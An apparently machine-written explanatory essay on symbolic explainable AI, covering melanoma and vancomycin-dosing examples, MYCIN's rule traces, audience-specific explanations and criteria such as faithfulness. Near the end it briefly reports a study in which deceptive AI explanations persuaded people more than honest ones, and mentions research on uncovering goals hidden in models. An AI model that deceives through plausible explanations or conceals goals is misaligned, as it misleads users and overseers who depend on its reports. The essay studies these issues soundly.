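# Explaining AI decisions in symbols that people can understand and use

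## What a symbolic explanation is, and why people might need one

A symbolic explanation describes an AI system's decision in words or logical terms that the reader already uses, such as named features, rules, conditions and reasons. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems intelligible, where the alternatives include heat maps, example images and charts of numerical weights. People need explanations because most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn their input into long lists of numbers, transform these through many layers and compute an answer from the last one. An engineer can print all of these numbers, but they will mean nothing to the doctor who has to act on the answer, or to the patient.

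Suppose a program classifies a magnified photograph of a mole as melanoma. A common way to explain this is a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. Here it might highlight the lower left of the mole. Another way is a sentence: "melanoma, because the lesion has grey patterns, and radial lines along part of its margin." *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) describes a diagnostic program with a built-in list of ten melanoma criteria, including these two features. The program infers melanoma when it detects at least two of the ten.

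The map highlights the lower left of the mole. If the dermatologist finds something suspicious there, she will tend to assume that the program relied on it, but she knows only where the network was sensitive, not why. The patch may also cover a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark, and networks do learn from such things when they happen to accompany a diagnosis. The sentence gives her two things to check. If she finds no radial lines, the diagnosis no longer holds under the program's own rule of two, and she has a specific reason to overrule it.

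The two forms can be combined. The melanoma program also outlines the region where it detected each feature, and *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that draws a separate saliency map for each concept. In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians trusted the program more and felt surer of their own diagnoses with explanations than without, but were no more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, found that explanations raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. Both studies compared explanations with bare predictions, so neither shows whether sentences work better than heat maps.

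### The basic terms

A *symbol*, such as "grey patterns", is a word, label or logical term that stands for a concept and that people can combine with other symbols into statements. A *concept* is a property or object that people recognise and name. The *vocabulary* of an explanation is the set of concepts a system may use in it, here the dermatologists' criteria.

*Grounding* is the link between a concept and the data or internal model states where that concept is present. For the melanoma program, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images, and the network learned from their annotations which arrangements of pixels count as a grey pattern. Grounding can fail without any outward sign, because a network that has learned the concept badly will still produce the same fluent sentence, but about the wrong moles.

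A *post hoc explanation* is one that a person or algorithm constructs afterwards for a model that was not built to be readable. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the output. The melanoma program detects its criteria first and derives the diagnosis from them, so its sentence describes a real step of the computation, though how the program gets from pixels to "grey patterns" stays hidden. Most explanations in the field lack that advantage: in a 2022 review cited by Chanda and colleagues (2024), 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI for magnified skin images used post hoc methods. These methods need no expert annotation, and many software libraries include them.

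### The argument for a symbolic interface

People often want symbols in AI for one of two unrelated reasons. Some believe that a machine must reason in symbols to reach human-level intelligence. Others want symbols so that people and machines can communicate. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) regard the first claim as unsettled and argue that symbols are justified for communication whether or not it is true.

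Kambhampati and colleagues argue for symbols by eliminating two alternatives. They dismiss the first, in which people learn to read the machine's internal representations, as a poor way to design our own future. In the second, people and machines exchange raw data, meaning images, videos and records of movement. This is already common. Engineers train some systems by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which behaviour they prefer. The method suits skills that nobody can put into words. But to teach a household robot never to carry hot drinks past the nursery, someone would have to judge clip after clip and hope that the robot inferred the right rule, when one sentence would have done. Kambhampati and colleagues say that exchanging information only in this form places an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people, above all in tasks that involve many successive decisions and a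 good deal of explicit knowledge.

The remaining option is symbols, so the system should maintain a *symbolic interface*, a layer that translates its representations into the user's concepts to give explanations, and translates the user's concepts back into its representations to take advice. In EXPAND, a system built by the same researchers, a person trains a learning program by naming the objects that matter in a scene. An object detector converts each name into a region of the image, so the trainer doesn't have to draw regions by hand, and the learning program still works with pixels. The symbols must already mean something to the person. A learning system may well form its own abstractions for efficiency, but there is little reason to expect them to match ours. The researchers want symbols to be available alongside pictures and demonstrations.

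Much of this argument depends on the premise about cognitive load, which the paper supports mainly by conjecturing that the same load may have led humans to evolve language. There is some experimental evidence from still images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers looked at photographs with saliency maps and judged whether the pictured object or a caption printed on the image had mattered more to the model. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes helped, often had no detectable effect and sometimes made performance worse. They helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, than when people had to classify the image themselves. A developer looking for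 a model's errors may therefore get more from them than a doctor diagnosing a patient. But the review left out video, and the argument about load is mostly about behaviour that unfolds over time, where it remains plausible but largely untested.

### Three models

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish three models. The agent bases its decisions on its own model, M^R. The human model, M^H, contains the person's capabilities, preferences and objectives. The third, M_h^R, is the person's model of the agent, which covers what they expect it to do and why.

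A delivery robot goes the long way round a building because, in its own model, M^R, the door to the short corridor is locked. The caretaker thinks the door is open, so the caretaker's model of the robot, M_h^R, predicts the short route, and the detour looks like a malfunction. Telling the caretaker "The door is locked" corrects the one item on which the two models differ. A caretaker who knew about the lock but believed the robot carried a key would need a different explanation. On this view, explaining means changing M_h^R, so whether an explanation is good depends on what M_h^R already contains. Advice depends on M_h^R too, because people instruct the agent they believe they have. A caretaker who thinks the robot cannot detect wet floors will tell it to avoid the lobby. The system uses M^H when it has to work out what the person wants, for example that parcels should arrive before nine.

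If M^R is a neural network, it may hold no separate item that corresponds to "the door is locked". The system then has to approximate M^R with a second model, built from the user's concepts, and draw its explanations from that. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is an approximation, that the grounding of its concepts will be "noisy at best", and that the vocabulary may lack the word the explanation needs. Because their design makes explanation post hoc, engineers have to establish its faithfulness case by case.

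### Symbols inside the system, or only at its surface

Some researchers think this concedes too much. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues argue in *Explaining Explaining* (2024) that a system can explain only if it first understands what it is doing, and that this requires an explicit base of knowledge, including causal knowledge. They think the explainable AI movement has avoided the problem by redefining "explanation". They repeat a criticism from Babic and colleagues (2021) that post hoc rationales are "not necessarily the actual reasons behind those predictions".

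Their alternative is an agent whose strategic decisions run on hand-built knowledge. In a demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find the keys he lost in his apartment. The vehicle's plan for finding a lost object requires the object's type, its features and the place where somebody last saw it. Danny's request supplies only the type, so the vehicle asks him for the rest, and a panel on the screen displays the reason the program acted on. When the vehicle finds the keys, it tells the drone that they are north of the couch and tells Danny that they are behind the couch.

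The panels leave out how the robots move and how they search a room, because learned components handle both. Nirenburg and colleagues accept this, pointing out that nobody needs a robot to explain how it keeps its balance and that people happily use machine translation without explanations. The disagreement is therefore about where the system makes the decision that somebody wants explained. The system can simply report a decision made in the knowledge-based layer, but an explanation of a network's decision has to be an approximation. Putting more decisions in the knowledge-based layer can reduce performance, since, as Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge at the outset, systems that use representations designed by humans often perform worse than systems that learn their own. The key search is a demonstration rather than an experiment, and it does not measure any such loss in performance.

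Recent work treats this as a matter of degree. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) rates systems on two spectrums, one for how they reason and one for how they exchange information with people. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, illustrates why the two need separate ratings. It writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check line by line, and users can give it new lemmas (intermediate results) in that language. But it cannot explain why it proposes one lemma over another, because a neural network makes that choice. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes an intermediate design, in which an industrial robot reasons over an ontology (a formal catalogue of concepts and their relations) and a language model only words the result. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano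 reviewed work from 2017 to June 2025 and sorted the field into methods that extract symbols from a trained network, methods that inject symbolic knowledge into one, and hybrids.

An interface also poses a risk because it influences M_h^R whether or not the interface is accurate. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) points out that chatbot designers adopted the layout of messaging apps, with text that streams in like speech and blinking dots that suggest reflection, and that these features shape people's idea of a system independently of what it can do. Fluent reasons in a familiar vocabulary could have the same effect. This is the best argument for caring about how the system works beneath the interface, but it doesn't show that everything there has to be symbolic.

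### What MYCIN's rules left out

The expert systems of the 1970s show that having symbols inside a system is not sufficient for explanation. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections, used if-then rules obtained from physicians. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) describes how it explained itself. Its builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could print any rule in English. Rule 9, for example, reads roughly: if the organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it is *Neisseria*. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule that required the answer and the goal that rule served. Typing WHY again moved the explanation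 one goal up the chain. Typing HOW showed the rules or answers behind an earlier conclusion. The printout translated the rules that had run, so there was little doubt that it was faithful to the program's reasoning.

William Clancey then tried to use the same rules to teach medical students, through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and found that the explanations accomplished surprisingly little. His standard example, from *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The reason is that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this because it could give the right advice without it. But a doctor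 needs to know about the teeth, and not just the rule, to decide that a grave infection matters more. MYCIN also could not explain why it pursued one hypothesis before another, and often the true reason was just the order in which somebody had typed in the rules.

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program's explanations followed its code exactly, including the bookkeeping. A doctor could read that the program had added a condition to a list and set a factor to 0.67, and still not realise that it was about to lower the dose. Swartout compared such a program to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked how the program calculated things,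 why its advice made sense and what its words meant. One user and the program had grounded the word "stable" differently, and the user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function covered a patient whose kidneys were steadily abnormal.

His remedy was a system called XPLAIN, which generated the advisory program from a model of medical causes and a set of treatment principles, and kept the reasons by storing the derivation. When a user asked why the new program requested the patient's potassium level, its explanation was that low potassium can cause a dangerous heart rhythm and digitalis raises the same risk, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low. The program didn't need these facts to run, but XPLAIN had used them to write it.

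A trace of the rules that ran can thus be faithful and still omit the justification, the reason those rules are good. A justification can also be helpful without being true. Clancey reports that medical students learned to link low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria that eat the glucose, although biologists had already discredited that story. He thought that a satisfying explanation must "make contact with already known concepts", which is why most people stop asking once they hear about the teeth and do not go on to the chemistry. By 1993 he also doubted that a rule has a single objective justification, and preferred to ask what each rule was meant to improve on, and for whom.

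Even the bare trace was useful to some people. Clancey (2019) recalled that MYCIN's builders used its explanations every day to refine their models of disease and diagnosis. A builder looking for a faulty rule needs to know which rules ran, and the trace lists them. But GUIDON's students needed the medical knowledge behind the rules, which nobody had written down.

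## Deciding who the explanation is for and what they will do with it

Like MYCIN's traces, explanations of machine-learning models have mostly been useful to the people who build the systems. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. In the organisations that used explanations, the readers were mostly engineers who wanted to debug a model or check it before release. Few explanations reached the people who used the model's output or were affected by it.

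### What developers and end users can change, know and ask

One company in the study analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers found that a model for detecting raised cheeks relied mainly on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer can act on that finding, for instance by changing the training data, but a driver can do nothing with it. Another firm, which explains credit models for lenders, produced statements such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". A risk analyst can use this to question whether the model should consider age at all, but applicants cannot change their age.

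The organisations kept explanations in-house for several reasons. The explanations often conflicted with experts' judgment, sometimes because the model had learned a coincidental pattern in the data. Some took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked exposing private data. One insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was slow and tended to select the same few highly unusual drivers for everyone.

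Developers, end users and affected people differ first in what they can change. A developer can alter the training data, the model or the interface. An end user, such as a doctor, can accept the output, overrule it, enter better data or ask a colleague. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an expert may want to impose a safety limit on a model but lack the authority to retrain it. An affected person, such as a patient, can supply a missing fact, ask somebody to review the decision or sometimes change their own circumstances.

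The developer, the doctor and the patient also know different things. The developer knows how the model was built but may not know whether its reasons make medical sense. The doctor can judge the reasons but not the software, and the patient may be the only one who knows what happened at home. So they ask different questions. *GFGE* (2026) gives examples in which developers examine the data or the structure of the model, experts check predictions against what their field knows, and affected people want the reason for an outcome or a way to get a different one.

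Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, collected such questions into a question bank for designers. Some are about the system in general: its data, output, performance and how it works. Others are about a single case: why this result, why not another, what if an input changed, what would produce a different result, and what could change without affecting it. They hold that an explanation can be suitable only for a question that somebody has. The bank is a good place to start an interview, but it doesn't replace one. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) tried it with people using an AI system and repeatedly found needs that the bank did not contain.

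Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, asked 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings, what they wanted to know about it. In a survey, they were curious about nearly everything, but most lost interest when asked how much effort they would make to find out. The exceptions were a few AI specialists and keen birders. One user preferred not to "ruin the mystique". But all 20 wanted information that would help them use the app better, such as how confident it was, where it tended to fail and which part of a recording contained the bird.

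The researchers then showed them mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. Fourteen of the 20 said they would use explanations to become better at identifying birds themselves, and some wanted to learn how to take photographs the app could handle. Only three, all with a strong AI background, thought of using them to send corrections to the developers. Users often complained that the heat maps only highlighted the bird. They preferred explanations that used named features, though several found "long beak" too general to be useful and one could not tell whether a score of 1.7 was good. The users saw only mock-ups because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, and a bird app is low-stakes. Still, a developer with a debugging tool would have little reason to think of the most popular use, learning to do the task without the system.

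*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) reports that technical people still produce most documentation and explanation tools for other technical people, and that few studies have compared what different groups need from generative AI.

### One recommended dose, explained to three people

Suppose a hospital patient is receiving vancomycin, an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood and that can damage them if too much builds up. The doctor has prescribed 1,000 mg every 12 hours. An AI system now recommends 750 mg, mainly because of a rise in creatinine, a waste product that accumulates in the blood when the kidneys slow down.

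The engineer who maintains the system needs something like this:

> The output is 750 mg. With creatinine set back from 1.4 to 0.9 and all other inputs fixed, the output is 1,000 mg. Plausible changes in age or weight change the output by less than 50 mg. The dialysis field was empty, and the data loader filled in "no". It did the same for 212 of the last 3,000 patients.

The engineer can pull up the 212 records, find out how many of those patients were in fact on dialysis (treatment in which a machine filters the blood), and repair the loader. None of this requires an opinion on whether 750 mg is right for this patient. The doctor does need one:

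> The system recommends 750 mg every 12 hours instead of 1,000 mg because creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 1.4 since Monday and the kidneys are probably clearing the drug more slowly. It found no dialysis record and assumed there was no dialysis. If a repeat test shows 1.0 or less, it will recommend 1,000 mg again.

The doctor can order the repeat test, correct the assumption about dialysis, or keep the higher dose because the infection is grave. The 212 other patients are no help at the bedside. The patient needs a third version:

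> We are lowering your antibiotic dose because your blood test suggests that your kidneys have slowed down, and too much of this drug can harm them. A computer program suggested the new dose and your doctor agreed. We will test your blood again tomorrow. Please tell us if you have taken ibuprofen or similar painkillers this week, because they can affect your kidneys too.

The last sentence matters most, because the patient may know about painkillers that appear in no record. All three versions depend on the claim that creatinine led the model to lower the dose. If the model responded to something else, the engineer will look in the wrong place, the doctor will order a pointless test, and the patient will hear a false reason.

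In *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems*, a study of a real AI tool for vancomycin dosing, clinicians asked for much of what is in the doctor's version. They wanted the rationale for the dose, the patient's whole clinical condition and a measure of risk, all inside the record system they already had open. One would not change a dose unless told of something like a 95% chance of overdosing, and would then want to know the basis for that number. Another mentioned that a dose that doesn't match the vial sizes wastes part of a vial, which an engineer is unlikely to guess from the model.

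The information shown with a suggested dose is important because the suggestion itself can influence what physicians prescribe. In the simulation reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their first prescriptions had varied widely even though they all had the same information. But giving clinicians reasons does not guarantee better doses. In the test reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians worked through forty patient records, and explanations improved accuracy only slightly, a difference that was not statistically significant. With eight clinicians, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

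### Twelve kinds of information and sixty actions

In the dose example, we matched information to action by common sense. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, tried to match them systematically by asking end users what they would do with each thing they learned. An explanation is *actionable* if it enables a specific person to decide or do something that they could not otherwise have decided or done on good grounds. Researchers had mostly studied actionability one application at a time, for example by asking whether an explanation helped a programmer fix a bug.

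They interviewed nine doctors, from first-year residents to clinicians with more than 30 years' experience, and five computer science teachers. Each doctor imagined being the physician in charge at a large hospital, using an AI system to choose drug doses for a patient whom other doctors were also treating. Each teacher imagined using an AI system to place students in courses at different levels. The participants first described their goals and the people they would talk to. Then they looked at a picture of an interface, which for the doctors was a mock patient record, and thought aloud about what they would do with it. The buttons did not work, so participants had to say what they expected to happen. Interviews lasted 72 minutes on average.

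The researchers sorted 737 quotations by the information a participant wanted and the action it would support. This produced 12 categories of information in four groups.

| Group | Information that participants wanted | Some of the actions they linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model exposure | How this person's data led to the output; what other data would have led to | Compare the output with other knowledge; consult a colleague; change a decision |
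| Model creation | The algorithm and its accuracy; its creators' assumptions about use; the sources of the data | Judge the model's performance; decide whether to use the system |
| User environment | Outside references they trust; the credentials of creators and other users; other users' experiences; who else shares the decision | Check the system's information; notice other options; share a decision and its reasons |
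| User accountability | How to get help or report an error; consequences for the user; consequences for patients, students and families | Ask for support; correct data; prevent harm |

Only the first group and part of the second resemble what explanation methods usually produce. Participants most often mentioned outside references, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards, that they could check the output against. The picture included a search bar for such material, which may have encouraged them. One doctor would weigh a colleague's rejection of the AI's advice differently depending on whether the colleague was a third-year resident or a pain specialist. Another wanted medical questions about the system answered within 20 minutes. A teacher who learned that a model was 95% accurate wondered what would happen to the other 5% of students.

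The catalogue has 60 actions of three kinds. Thirteen are done with the system, such as correcting a value or asking for more information. Seventeen are done in the world, such as phoning a pharmacist, speaking to a parent or giving up on the system. The other 30 are mental, such as comparing options, setting expectations and judging how far to trust the model. In the interviews, the researchers counted 2,190 mental actions, compared with 200 actions with the system and 270 in the world.

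Mansi and colleagues conclude that evaluations have neglected mental actions. That seems right, since a doctor who decides after careful thought to leave a dose alone has used the explanation, although an observer would see nothing happen. But the count of mental actions is weak evidence, because people who think aloud in front of a static picture will naturally report a lot of thinking. The category is also very broad. If "understand the model" counts as an action, almost any explanation that somebody understands is actionable, and the term excludes little. One doctor said that information about the model's variables would make them trust it more, but in the first melanoma study, clinicians' trust rose without an improvement in accuracy. A change of belief is worth aiming for when it is relevant to a decision, so it helps to write down which decision.

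### From a piece of information to a step

Mansi and colleagues illustrate how to use their catalogue with a system that helps child-welfare workers decide which reports of possible harm to investigate. Its designers might expect a risk score to make workers change their decision about a case. When asked, the workers may say that few of them would, and that most would first discuss the case with a colleague. The designers can then show how other workers handled similar cases and how experienced those workers were, and check whether the discussions take place.

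The same method turns the doctor's explanation of the vancomycin dose into a list of predictions, each starting from a category in the catalogue.

| Information | What the doctor reads | Expected change of belief | Expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's data | Creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.4 | The lower dose fits, or does not fit, what I know of this patient | Accept the dose or call the pharmacist |
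| Other possible outcomes | At 1.0 or less, the recommendation returns to 1,000 mg | One test could settle this | Order a repeat test |
| Data sources | The system found no dialysis record | The system may have missed something | Check the patient's notes |
| Others who share the decision | The kidney team changed a drug this morning | My dose could interfere with theirs | Message the kidney team |
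| Ways to get help | The on-call pharmacist answers within 20 minutes | I can resolve a doubt before the next dose | Report the error or ask |

Filling in the last column quickly exposes weak entries. "The model is 95% accurate" has no obvious step to put beside it. It might lead a hospital to buy the system or a doctor to stop using it, but it doesn't help the doctor choose tonight's dose. The last two rows add to the original explanation, which covered only the model and its data. Each row can also turn out to be wrong. If doctors read the line about dialysis but never open the notes, the designers know which sentence to rewrite or remove.

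The wording of feedback also needs care, because participants in the interviews used "the system" to mean the model, the explanation and the buttons together. If a doctor complains that the system does not fit how the ward works, a developer may start adjusting the model even though the problem is that the explanation is three screens away from the prescription.

The catalogue provides candidates for such a table, but it doesn't measure what doctors and teachers need. Fourteen people, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts, described what they would do in imagined situations, which is an uncertain guide to what they do on a busy shift. Patients and students appear only in what the professionals said about them, and developers don't appear at all. The child-welfare case is also an illustration, so nobody has yet shown that designers who use the catalogue produce better explanations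 than designers who don't. Mansi and colleagues call the study formative and expect other professions to differ.

### Actionability as a standard for research

A demand for useful explanations can apply to a whole research field as well as to a single product. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. The paper calls research actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability itself. This is stricter than the interview catalogue, because understanding a model better does not count unless it changes someone's decision.

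They grade research on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely a paper specifies the action: "could inform safety research" scores low and exact instructions score high. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works. In the vancomycin case, "check the empty dialysis fields" is a concrete suggestion for the engineer, and it is validated if repairing the loader reduces dosing errors. For the doctor, "order a repeat test" is just as concrete, but validating it would require comparing doctors who had the explanation with doctors who did not.

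Both grades depend on the intended reader. Orgad and colleagues note that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels were active. They do not assume that current methods serve developers well either. A finding such as "layers 7 and 9 interact together" is too vague for someone trying to fix a fault. They also ask researchers to compare their methods with ordinary alternatives, such as rewording the instructions to a language model, and not only with other interpretability methods. An elaborate analysis is not worth the effort if five minutes of rewording leads to the same repair.

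Their proposal starts from the view that the field produces many methods but has little practical effect. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable. Moshkovitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method. They also surveyed people who had worked with explanation methods, and report that 38.2% could not integrate explanations into their workflows and 44.1% struggled to communicate them to decision-makers.

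Those two percentages come from 34 respondents who had used post hoc methods, so they stand for 13 and 15 people. About 71% of the 34 worked in academia and 18% in industry, so this is mainly a survey of researchers. The questionnaire's wording was also milder than the summary's. Respondents ticked that they "encountered challenges integrating" the methods into their workflow, and that it was challenging to understand the results or explain them to end users. Someone who managed to do these things with difficulty could have ticked both options. About three-quarters said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly.

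Another nine respondents had used only models that are readable by design, and three of them also reported trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. The sample is too small to prove much, but the result fits Clancey's experience with MYCIN. Developers of a readable model don't have to reconstruct its reasons, but they still have to find out what the reader needs.

The best-known objection to all this is that nobody can tell in advance which research will prove useful. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compares interpretability to glassmaking in Venice around 1600. The glassmakers already had a valuable product in spectacles, and telescopes soon proved useful for spotting distant ships. Galileo instead pointed one at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau argues that researchers should likewise study what thinking and meaning are in neural networks, even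 where they see no practical reason to. He does not dismiss users' needs, however. Of the three aims he describes for his laboratory, he considers expanding human insight the most important, for example by teaching people things that only an AI system has learned, and he thinks the field does too little of it.

The advocates of actionability mostly accept the point. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found that certain layers of language models work like a memory, using keys to retrieve stored values. The study recommended no action, but other researchers later used the idea to build methods for correcting individual facts inside a model. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay Bau was answering, Nanda and colleagues (2025) also allow for projects that begin in curiosity, but ask that they eventually succeed on a concrete test problem, such as uncovering a goal that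 someone has deliberately hidden in a model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that claim to be useful to somebody, but exempt research that mainly aims to understand networks scientifically. That distinction seems fair. A researcher can study how a network represents kidney function without having any doctor in mind, but one who offers the result to doctors should be able to name the decision it will improve.

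## Setting the criteria for an adequate explanation

Once designers know which decision an explanation should improve, they need a way to tell whether the explanation is good enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people in the field. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either did not test faithfulness or assumed it. Designers can check each of the seven criteria below. The failures described with them all come from the vancomycin case.

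| Criterion | What it requires | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The stated reason really changed the output | The model responded to age, so the doctor's repeat creatinine test settles nothing |
| Understandable to this reader | The reader can say what it means | The patient reads "creatinine 1.4" and cannot tell whether that is bad |
| Answers the question asked | It addresses the alternative the person had in mind | The doctor wonders why the system did not stop the drug, and reads why 750 is better than 1,000 |
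| Selective | It omits what this reader already knows or cannot use | The doctor gets forty input values, with creatinine on line 31 |
| Sufficient for the purpose | It covers everything the decision depends on | It omits the assumption that the patient is not on dialysis |
| Actionable | It supports a step this reader can take | It blames "kidney trends" and gives no value at which the dose would change |
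| Open to challenge | The reader can dispute it and somebody can correct it | The patient suspects that the laboratory swapped two samples, but has nobody to tell |

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but rarely sufficient. A saliency map of a mammogram may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but still not help them decide what to do next. Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for people who only want to know whether to rely on a single output, since such people may not need an account of the model at all.

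Faithfulness is also hard to reduce to one test. Researchers check saliency maps by scrambling the model's weights to see whether the map changes, by altering the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes, or by retraining the model on images with those pixels removed. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of faithfulness means little without the name of the test.

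### What people like and what informs them

Several of the criteria come from research on how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and highlighted four findings. Explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another (the "foil"). They are selected, because people pick one or two causes out of many. They are social, because a speaker fits them to what the listener seems to believe. Finally, probabilities matter less than causes, so a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%.

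The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* illustrates most of this. Oxygen in the air and faulty seals both contributed, but people cite the seals because oxygen is present at every launch, including the successful ones, and the listener already knows about it.

These findings should not be turned directly into design rules, because much of the evidence is about which explanations people prefer rather than which are correct. In one experiment that Miller describes, participants read about Cheryl, who has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. They preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy than by a combination of lack of exercise, mononucleosis and a stomach virus. That preference may be reasonable, since three separate causes are usually less likely to occur together than one cause is to occur alone. But in a later experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo,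 people often still chose the single cause after learning how common each disease was, even where the combination was more probable. Miller suggests that a system meant to generate trust might give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or even more. This would be dangerous in diagnosis, because doctors would more readily accept an explanation that was more likely to be wrong.

Kulesza and colleagues, whose work Miller also reviews, measured understanding directly by giving people song recommendations with explanations, then asking them why the system had recommended a song. The explanations varied in soundness (whether the content was correct) and completeness (how many of the underlying causes it covered). Explanations that were both sound and complete gave people the most accurate understanding of the system, but people found that they took a lot of effort to use. Complete explanations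 with some errors taught people more than correct ones with gaps, although people trusted the ones with errors less. So the one or two causes that people normally give each other may be too few for someone who needs to understand a system.

An explanation has to address the alternative the reader is asking about, because an answer about a different one leaves the question open even if the reader likes it. It also has to fit what the reader knows, as in the example of the caretaker and the locked door. The finding about probabilities is mainly about what satisfies people. Lombrozo's participants relied less on simplicity when they saw the probability of the combined diseases directly, so a number can improve a judgment even if nobody would have asked for it.

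### Short, convincing and wrong

Suppose a lender's model decides 10,000 loan applications, and a short set of rules reproduces 92% of its decisions. The lender sends each applicant the rule that covers their case. For 800 people, the rule gives the opposite of the decision they received, so it cannot explain that decision.

The average shows little about who the mismatched applicants are. If the model refuses 8% of applicants, the rule "approve everyone" also reaches 92%, but its 800 mismatches are the refused applicants, who are the people who want a reason. The mismatches may also be concentrated in one group. If 300 of them fall among 500 applicants with foreign credit histories, the rules fit 40% of that group and about 95% of everyone else. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of explanations differs by race and gender, and that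 simplified models tend to be least accurate in borderline cases, where people would most need an explanation.

The lender can find the 800 by running the rules and the model on every case, and then explain those decisions some other way. The remaining 9,200 are harder to check, because rules can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal record both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that cites race could reproduce the predictions well even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, of depending on race.

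Longer rules would reduce the 800 but would be harder to follow. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for complex tasks. Leaving out small terms, their inequality is:

> expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the correct outputs

Perplexity is low when a model gives high probability to the right outputs. Complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. If the task is complex and the model's perplexity is low, the explanation has to be long, and people can read and remember only so much. But the theorem covers explanations from which someone could compute the model's behaviour on every possible input, and the doctor needs to understand only one dose. Suzuki and Wang therefore recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that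 matter for the application. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input, though possibly one that nobody ever submits.

Readers are unlikely to catch errors in an explanation on their own. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,199 people rated news headlines before and after seeing an AI system's verdict and explanation. Deceptive explanations changed their ratings more than honest ones, for both true and false headlines. The explanations were about the news, not the system's own workings, so the experiment did not test faithfulness. Still, it suggests that designers should not treat the fact that readers are convinced as evidence that an explanation is correct.

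### The case for models that people can read from the start

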